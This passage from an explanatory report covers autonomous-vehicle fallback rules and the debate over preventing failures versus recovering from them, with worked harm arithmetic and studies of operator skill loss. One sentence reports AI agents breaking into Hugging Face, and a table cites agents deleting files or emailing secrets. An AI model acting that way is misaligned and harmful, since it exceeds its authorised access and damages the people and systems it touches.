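Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them. SAE J3016 provides terminology but no test for fallback, which it defines as the response of a person or the driving system after a failure that affects the driving, or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. The person may continue driving or stop the car, whereas the system's fallback always aims for a minimal risk condition.

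UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers faults and how the vehicle responds to them. It sets no pass mark, so the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle recovers well enough, and an assessor judges the argument. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer can reduce a hazard that arises without a malfunction by restricting a function or handing over control. The manufacturer also sets its own acceptance criteria and monitors its vehicles after release.

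### California's rules

California adopted much more specific rules in April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a manufacturer to describe how a car can come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system. As far as practicable, the car must move a safe distance away from active lanes. For driverless cars, the manufacturer must also have a redundant communications network and describe what its staff do once a car reaches a minimal risk condition.

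Since 1 July 2026, further duties apply to driverless cars below 10,001 pounds:

- Staff must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and they must know the car's situation.
- An official standing near the car must be able to reach those staff by voice within 30 seconds.
- Staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
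- When officials order cars out of an area, the company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

These duties address several problems from the blackout, such as the long waits on Waymo's hotline. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must explain to emergency crews how to remove a car from the road and support the crews' training.

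The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction. The regulation sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car stuck at a blocked junction may be unable to do so.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company's safety case to describe how it tests its response to incidents, for example through simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. The safety case must give the average and maximum delay of the link to remote assistants, and explain how the company checked that its operations can tolerate such delays. The rules do not specify how large a drill must be or what result counts as a success. The general test for a permit is that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that is not in the rules' list of definitions.

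The reporting rules define a "vehicle immobilization" narrowly, as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits for advice and then drives on by itself does not count, however long it waited. Over 96% of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo counted in the blackout ended this way, so the company would have had to report fewer than 64 as immobilizations under this definition.

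### The United Nations rules

The United Nations forum adopted its global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

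GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, summarises the global text. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, and they must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs also records a June proposal that would require them to document the limits of each simulation tool and describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and redundant parts. According to Sidley, the draft contained no single numerical performance standard.

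The duty to report recoveries is limited here too. One reportable event is a vehicle's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (the new name for a minimal risk condition) when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE proposed clearer wording for this item because, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the text did not require a report under it when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or conflicted with other road users while stopping. The forum made further changes, including to the fallback requirements, before it adopted Regulation 185. If the reporting item kept that meaning, a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road, as in Wuhan, could count as a successful fallback.

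### The United Kingdom and ships

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle that can ask a person to take over must also be able to handle the situation safely if that person does not respond. For journeys without such a person, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves most details to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

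The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has written a voluntary code for autonomous ships and plans to bring a mandatory version into force in January 2032. Drafts of the code describe a fallback state, which a ship enters when it can no longer stay within the conditions its designers planned for. The right fallback state depends on where the ship is, because a ship may drift safely for hours in the open sea but could run aground within minutes in a narrow channel.

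### Where the rules leave gaps

| Document | Requires a fallback? | Sets a level of performance for recovery? | Covers fleet-wide failure? | Requires reports of recoveries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | No, only defines one | No | No | No |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must cover the response to faults | No pass mark | No separate test | The manufacturer tracks safety indicators |
| ISO 21448 | One possible measure | The manufacturer sets its own criteria | No separate test | The manufacturer monitors vehicles in service |
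| UN rules | Yes | No single figure | No separate test | Failures to reach a safe stop |
| California's rules | Yes | Only for answering officials and redirecting the fleet | Partly, through orders to leave an area | Immobilisations, and takeovers after system failures at level 3 |
| UK Act | Yes, if a person does not take over; otherwise the operator must respond | Only a general level of safety | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
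| Code for ships (drafts) | Yes | No single figure | No separate test | Existing rules require reports of hazardous situations to the ship's own company |

None of these documents states how often a recovery must succeed. California's numbers measure how fast the staff respond, so a company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave a car blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes. A single success rate for all recoveries would be hard to justify, because stopping on a quiet street is much easier than leaving a freeway with a broken sensor. Regulators could still set a maximum time for clearing an emergency route and require companies to show in drills that they can meet it.

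California's rules also leave a gap around fleet growth. A company must apply again before it adds a new type of road, raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph or changes their operating hours. The list does not include adding cars, although a larger fleet can overwhelm a recovery plan that worked for a small one. Koopman and Cummings both want operators to meet extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The state can reduce a fleet that has become a danger, but by then the public has already been exposed to it.

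The reports also leave out most successful recoveries. If a company reports 20 immobilisations in a quarter, its cars may have fallen back 25 times or 20,000 times. Recovery would have failed four times in five in the first case and once in a thousand attempts in the second. A count of fallbacks, with the place and length of each stop, would let regulators calculate the failure rate.

Finally, a recording can end too early. California requires cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision but sets no minimum for the time afterwards. The Cruise car began to drag the woman almost two seconds after it hit her. A May 2026 proposal for the global rules would require cars to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would have covered most of the dragging, which ended 8.8 seconds after the impact.

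## When is recovery the better strategy, and when must failure be prevented?

Most current rules require an autonomous vehicle to have a fallback but let the company decide how much to invest in it. A robotaxi company can spend a million dollars on better cameras, which prevent failures, or on more remote assistants, who help cars recover from them. Researchers in politics, computing and accident prevention have argued that recovery deserves more attention than it usually gets. Some safety engineers think this advice can be dangerous.

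### Anticipation and resilience

In *Anticipation versus resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguishes two ways of coping with danger. In *anticipation*, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a medicine. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. His example is a drug industry that invents medicines for new diseases.

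Resilience in this sense covers only part of recovery, because Wildavsky's argument is mainly about dangers for which nobody has written a routine. A delivery robot that reverses out of a lane is also recovering from a failure, but its designers foresaw that failure and programmed the response.

Wildavsky bases the choice between prevention and resilience on uncertainty. Prevention works best when people know what will happen, when it will happen, how to stop it and how much effort that takes, and then act on what they know. He considers resilience inferior only under those strict conditions. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reviews Wildavsky's book and reduces the conditions to two: change must be predictable, and people must know what to do about it. If either condition fails, Wildavsky wants more resilience and less prevention, because a preventive measure may do more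 harm than good and uses up resources. Low sun meets both conditions, since its position is predictable and a lens hood helps. Wet concrete that looks like road probably met neither condition before a robotaxi drove into it.

Wildavsky defended risk-taking but still wanted some prevention. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a journal written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, he argued that the possible dangers are endless, so a society that guards against all of them has no resources left to respond to the one that occurs. But he also wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) argue that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people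 would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

Short's main objection concerns fairness. Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society but gives little attention to who receives which. If a robotaxi fleet learns by trial and error, future passengers benefit, but an error may injure a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

Short also disputes the evidence that trial and error makes people safer. Wildavsky infers that the safety benefits of new technology outweigh its dangers because society is becoming safer. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have discovered through careful monitoring. Some of that monitoring happened only because governments took an active, anticipatory role, so part of the improvement in safety may be due to anticipation, the strategy Wildavsky criticises.

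### Recovery-oriented computing

In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reached a similar position from experience with internet services. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, describe a Google cluster of about 8,000 computers, roughly 1% of which failed each year because of memory faults. That risk is negligible for a single computer, but the cluster lost more than one machine a week. Human operators also caused around half of the failures in several studies of large systems. Brown and Patterson concluded that engineers should accept failures as normal and design for fast repair.

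Their measure of success was *availability*, the share of time for which a system works. If *U* is the average time a system runs before it fails and *R* is the average time to repair it, availability is

*A* = *U*/(*U* + *R*)

A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99.90%. Engineers can raise this to 99.95% by doubling the time between failures or by halving the repair time.

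Fox's *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* gives practical reasons to focus on shortening repairs. Few customers could check manufacturers' claims that their disks ran for 120 years on average before failing, but anyone can time a repair that takes a few hours. Shorter outages also annoy fewer people at once. In April 2002, a 280-minute outage at the auction site eBay made the news. Six minutes of downtime every week would have produced about the same availability over a year and attracted much less attention.

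Recovery can prevent failures. Long-running programs accumulate small errors and use up memory, so engineers can restart them on a schedule before they crash. Fox's team divided the software for a satellite ground station into parts that could restart separately, which made recovery three to four times as fast.

These researchers treat recovery as an addition to prevention. Brown and Patterson recommend well-tested software and duplicate hardware because both reduce how many failures recovery has to handle. Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Recovery-oriented computing*, add that recovery can fail too, and advise several lines of defence.

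#### Why availability is not safety

Availability measures the share of time a system is working, not the harm it does while working or failing. Brakes that fail for two seconds a year are available more than 99.99999% of the time, but that failure can kill somebody. A robotaxi with a flat battery in a depot is unavailable but endangers nobody. A system can also do harm while it is available, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

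The eBay comparison can also mislead designers of moving machines. Replacing one long outage with 52 short ones works well for a website, but a car whose perception software fails for a second every week could hit something during any of those failures. One long outage while the car is in the depot may be safer.

Fast repair makes a machine safer only if it finishes before the failure affects anyone. Fox credits a colleague with observing that quick recovery in one layer of a system can appear as fewer failures in the layer above. For example, if a car's perception software fails but restarts in 20 milliseconds, and the car still brakes on time, the failure doesn't affect the pedestrian.

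### What resilience engineering adds

Faster restarts help with failures that a program can detect and repair. Resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found, studies how people and organisations cope when neither the program nor the procedure fits the situation.

Hollnagel's central claim is that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. When an air traffic controller departs from the normal sequence to save time, this usually keeps traffic moving but occasionally contributes to an accident. If managers suppress all such variation, they also lose the adjustments that work. He therefore wants organisations to dampen only the variation that is heading towards harm.

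Woods is more concerned with what happens when events push a system past its limits. A brittle system collapses suddenly. He calls the ability to adapt instead, by extending what the system can do, *graceful extensibility*. A hospital has it if, after a train crash, it can call in staff, postpone routine operations and treat patients in corridors. A robotaxi company would have it if its managers noticed that requests for help were rising, stopped new trips and moved trained staff from other work before the queue grew out of control.

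This kind of recovery needs spare people, time and authority, which look wasteful on an ordinary day.

### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. In *Safety III* (2020), she rejects the way Hollnagel's later books describe safety engineering. Those books present Safety-II as the alternative to an older Safety-I.

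Leveson's first criticism is that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment imply a belief that designers can foresee everything that may go wrong. Leveson says that in 40 years of work she has met no engineer who believes this. Engineers who thought they had foreseen and prevented everything would calculate a risk of zero and need no assessment.

Leveson also denies that safety engineering mainly reacts to accidents. American safety standards from 1914 required engineers to define hazards and find ways to eliminate them by design. Since the 1950s, the American defence industry has looked for hazards before building a system, a practice called System Safety. She thinks Hollnagel has confused this work with workplace safety, a separate field that often blames workers for their own injuries. She agrees with much of his criticism of that field.

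One of her examples is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Before then, the navy had lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. In the 57 years to 2020, it lost none that was in the programme, though other improvements may have contributed. SUBSAFE is hard to classify as either prevention or recovery, because the hazard it aims to prevent is a submarine's inability to control flooding and recover from it. The navy uses inspections, audits and training to keep a means of recovery working.

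Leveson's most serious charge is that relying on people to adapt can excuse poor design. If a company expects its operators to cope with anything, it has less reason to fix a confusing display, and it can blame the operators when they fail. She cites the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The accident report listed the crew's confusion about the automation as a cause, but she believes the cause was the confusing automation itself.

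She ranks the aims of design in this order:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. If that is impossible, make it occur less often.
3. If it still occurs, keep it from causing an accident.
4. If there is an accident anyway, limit the damage.

Recovery starts at the third step. Leveson prefers elimination to recovery because a hazard that cannot occur needs no response, and even an excellent response sometimes fails.

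People can still recover from hazards that designers missed, but she argues that the design has to give them a warning in time to prevent the loss, accurate information about the system's state, and some action that will help. In several incidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, and the pilots learned of the problem too late to diagnose it. Cruise's remote staff had the same difficulty, because the car had started dragging the woman before they connected.

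At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, the operators could not take effective action. The reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the operators still needed power to cool the fuel, and they lost it when the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. Leveson mistakenly writes that the loss of power kept them from shutting down the nuclear reaction, but her point still holds, because skilled people could not do what they knew was necessary.

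She argues that studying successful work will not reveal such weaknesses, because an operator can do something dangerous for years before the other conditions for an accident occur. For example, unstable approaches usually end in a safe landing.

### What resilience engineers can answer

The criticism that Hollnagel attacks a straw man is strongest for his description of engineers and weakest for his description of managers. In the Dutch air force squadron, managers expected full compliance, and staff hid workarounds that nobody had tested for new risks. The squadron operated sophisticated aircraft, so attitudes like those of Safety-I also occur in complex workplaces. Hollnagel may be right about how some organisations operate aircraft even if Leveson is right about how engineers design them.

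Resilience engineers can also deny that they want to replace prevention. Leveson complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing practices and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II. The two sides are therefore much closer in practice than they sound.

Their best answer is that a design is never complete. According to the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity, Leveson considers reliance on human adaptation dangerous, while many resilience engineers consider it inevitable. The blog's author accepts both claims. Engineers should reduce the need for people to adapt, and organisations should build the expertise to adapt well when needed.

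Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Leveson writes that in engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", the behaviour that arises when the parts work together. One reason she gives is that engineers know the design and control changes to it. Neither condition fully holds for a robotaxi, which relies on learned software and drives on streets that other people change. The resilience engineers therefore have a stronger case for autonomous vehicles than for submarines.

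Researchers could test how well companies predict hazards by counting how many of a fleet's first 100 serious incidents involved hazards listed in the company's pre-release analysis. A count of 90 would support Leveson's confidence in prediction, while 30 would support the resilience engineers. Reviewers would have to reject vague entries such as "the car may hit an object", which would cover almost any incident.

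Other differences are about emphasis. Both sides want operators to have good information, room to act and a say in the design. Given a month of work, Leveson would spend it finding and removing hazards, while Hollnagel would spend more of it watching people do the job well. Evidence about a company's hazards can help its managers choose between these priorities, but no general fact about safety will settle the choice for every company.

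### The arithmetic of the trade

The two strategies can produce exactly the same benefit. Consider a fleet that has ten dangerous failures per million hours of operation and recovers from 90% of them, which leaves one harm. Let *N* be the number of failures, *s* the share from which the fleet recovers, *M* the number of additional false activations of the fallback, and *c* the average harm from each. The expected number of harms is

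*H* = *N*(1 − *s*) + *Mc*

| Change | Failures | Recovered | Additional false activations | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Prevent half of the failures | 5 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recover more often | 10 | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Recover more often by using a more sensitive monitor | 10 | 95% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Prevent half of the failures and use the sensitive monitor | 5 | 95% | 100 | 0.75 |

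Raising the recovery rate from 90% to 95% means fixing half of the recoveries that now fail. Those are probably the hardest ones, so this may not be easier than halving the number of failures.

The more sensitive monitor in the table triggers 100 needless stops, which cause an average of one harm per 200 stops. This cancels the monitor's entire benefit. The monitor would be worthwhile if needless stops did less harm, perhaps because the cars drove only on quiet streets.

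The last row is worse than preventing half of the failures and leaving the monitor unchanged. With only five failures, the sensitive monitor avoids 0.25 harms but still causes 0.5. A monitor that suits an unreliable machine can therefore become harmful as the machine improves. Engineers should review the monitor's threshold after each major improvement in prevention.

An average recovery rate can also hide which failures cause harm. Suppose the fleet always recovers from nine of its ten failures and never from the tenth. Preventing five of the nine would halve the number of failures without reducing the harm. It would also lower the recovery rate from 90% to 80%, even though no recovery had become less reliable. Preventing only the tenth failure would remove all the harm.

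Engineers can confirm from ordinary operation that failures have halved much more easily than they can confirm that recovery has improved. By a standard statistical calculation, they would need about five million hours of operation before a change and five million after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from ten failures per million hours to five. To distinguish 95% recovery from 90%, they would need more than 400 failures with each version, which would take over 40 million hours per version at ten failures per million hours. Fox's argument that repair is easier to measure than reliability applies to how long a repair takes, not to how often recovery from a rare failure succeeds.

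### Which failures need prevention most?

The numbers in the formula depend on the kind of failure. Four considerations make a large difference:

| Failure | Can designers predict it? | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Time to respond | Shared cause? | Where to put most effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software agent deletes a file | Yes | Yes, from a backup | Hours or days | Only if the backup is lost too | Recovery |
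| A software agent emails a secret to a stranger | Yes | No | None after sending | Usually not | Prevention |
| Low sun blinds a robot at a crossing | Yes | Not if somebody is hurt | A second or two | Yes, for robots facing the same way | Prevention |
| A car drives into an unfamiliar material | Not the first time | Usually, at a cost | Seconds | Possibly, for cars with the same software | Recovery at first, then prevention |
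| A power cut leaves a fleet waiting for advice | Yes, except for the date | Not if an ambulance is late | Minutes | Yes | Both |

**Predictability.** Engineers cannot design a specific barrier against a danger they have not imagined, as Wildavsky argues, but recovery may also fail against it, because a fallback relies on assumptions about what may go wrong too. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) compares risk-based and resilience-based approaches. He notes that people have sometimes favoured resilience for such threats, but finds the two approaches comparably suitable.

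When a failure can cause irreversible harm, prevention deserves more effort than the number of failures alone would suggest, because even a very good recovery rate may leave too much of that harm. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but learning from a death does not restore what the victim lost.

The hardest case is an irreversible harm that nobody can predict, but engineers can still limit exposure to it. A car that drives at 15 miles per hour does less damage in a collision than a faster one, even if its designers never considered that kind of collision. A company that starts with 20 cars limits how many people its first unexpected failures can harm. These preventive limits do not require engineers to list the hazards in advance. Wildavsky recommends sampling the unknown "in small doses". Leveson goes further and says that the limits of resilience should influence whether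 people build extremely dangerous systems and how much autonomy they allow.

Recovery depends on having enough time to respond. A six-minute repair is fast for an auction site but far too slow for a car heading towards a pedestrian. When there is too little time, a preventive limit such as a lower speed may make recovery possible.

Short points out that Wildavsky's argument for backups holds only if the backups fail independently. The tsunami at Fukushima caused the emergency and disabled the means of responding to it. A shared cause can also overwhelm a working recovery system, as happened in the Wuhan stoppage. A faulty update that stops 100 cars at once adds as much to a company's annual total of stoppages as 100 separate breakdowns, so a company that looks only at that total will underestimate the value of preventing the faulty update.

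### When a safety net weakens prevention

Better recovery can make people less careful about prevention. Suppose the example fleet improves its recovery rate to 95%, and its managers respond by testing new software less thoroughly. If failures rise from 10 to 20 per million hours, harms return to 20 × 0.05 = 1 per million hours.

Drivers sometimes take more risks when a safety system protects them. In Munich in the 1980s, researchers compared taxis with anti-lock brakes to similar taxis without them. Both groups had about the same number of accidents, apparently because drivers with the better brakes turned more sharply and followed other cars more closely. But not every safety system has this effect. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half in American studies. Drivers may compensate less for a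 system they seldom notice.

Organisations can relax in the same way. Before its fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the test car and relied on the human operator to intervene. It had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, which weakened the human oversight it depended on.

Leveson uses the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 to describe how such decisions can persist. Engineers at NASA kept finding and fixing problems, which encouraged a belief that they had fixed the important ones. Managers then gave safety work less money and a lower priority. No accident followed immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless and pressure for more cuts grew.

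A company can detect this drift by counting failures separately from harms. If a fleet's failures rise from 10 to 15 while its recovery rate rises from 90% to 95%, its harms fall from 1 to 0.75 on average. Its managers should still find out why the cars are failing more often, because the fallback may not be able to handle the next unfamiliar failure.

### When people lose the skill to recover

Prevention and automatic recovery have a side effect, which is that people get less practice at controlling the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation. But operators who rarely control the process lose the skill to do it, and they need more skill than before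 when they take over, because something unusual has happened. They also need time to work out what the process is doing, because they have not been controlling it.

Monitoring an automated system does not keep human operators ready to intervene. Bainbridge cites evidence that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, in which people seldom need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

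At ten failures per million hours, a person who supervises one machine for 1,800 hours a year would see a failure about once every 55 years, so many operators would retire without seeing one. Someone who supervises 40 machines would see one about every 17 months, which is still too little practice at responding to failures when there may be only a few seconds to do it.

Later evidence supports Bainbridge's concern, but not for every skill. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still mostly scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Practising only manual control would therefore miss the skills most at risk.

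In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues found a possible loss of skill among 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors in Poland within months of their starting to use an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. The study looked only at examinations done without the system. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

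Operators' loss of skill can cancel the benefit of prevention, just as carelessness cancels the benefit of recovery. If engineers cut failures from ten to five per million hours but the operators, now out of practice, recover from only 80% of them, the fleet is back to 5 × 0.2 = 1 harm per million hours.

Simulated emergencies can replace some of the missing practice, especially if they vary and come without warning. Operators can also do part of the normal work by hand, if this doesn't add more risk than the practice removes. A company should measure how well its operators recover from a failure at the end of a long, quiet shift, because they will probably be in a similar state when a real one happens. If they can't respond in time, more training may not be enough, and the company has to either prevent the failure or give the machine a fallback that works without them.
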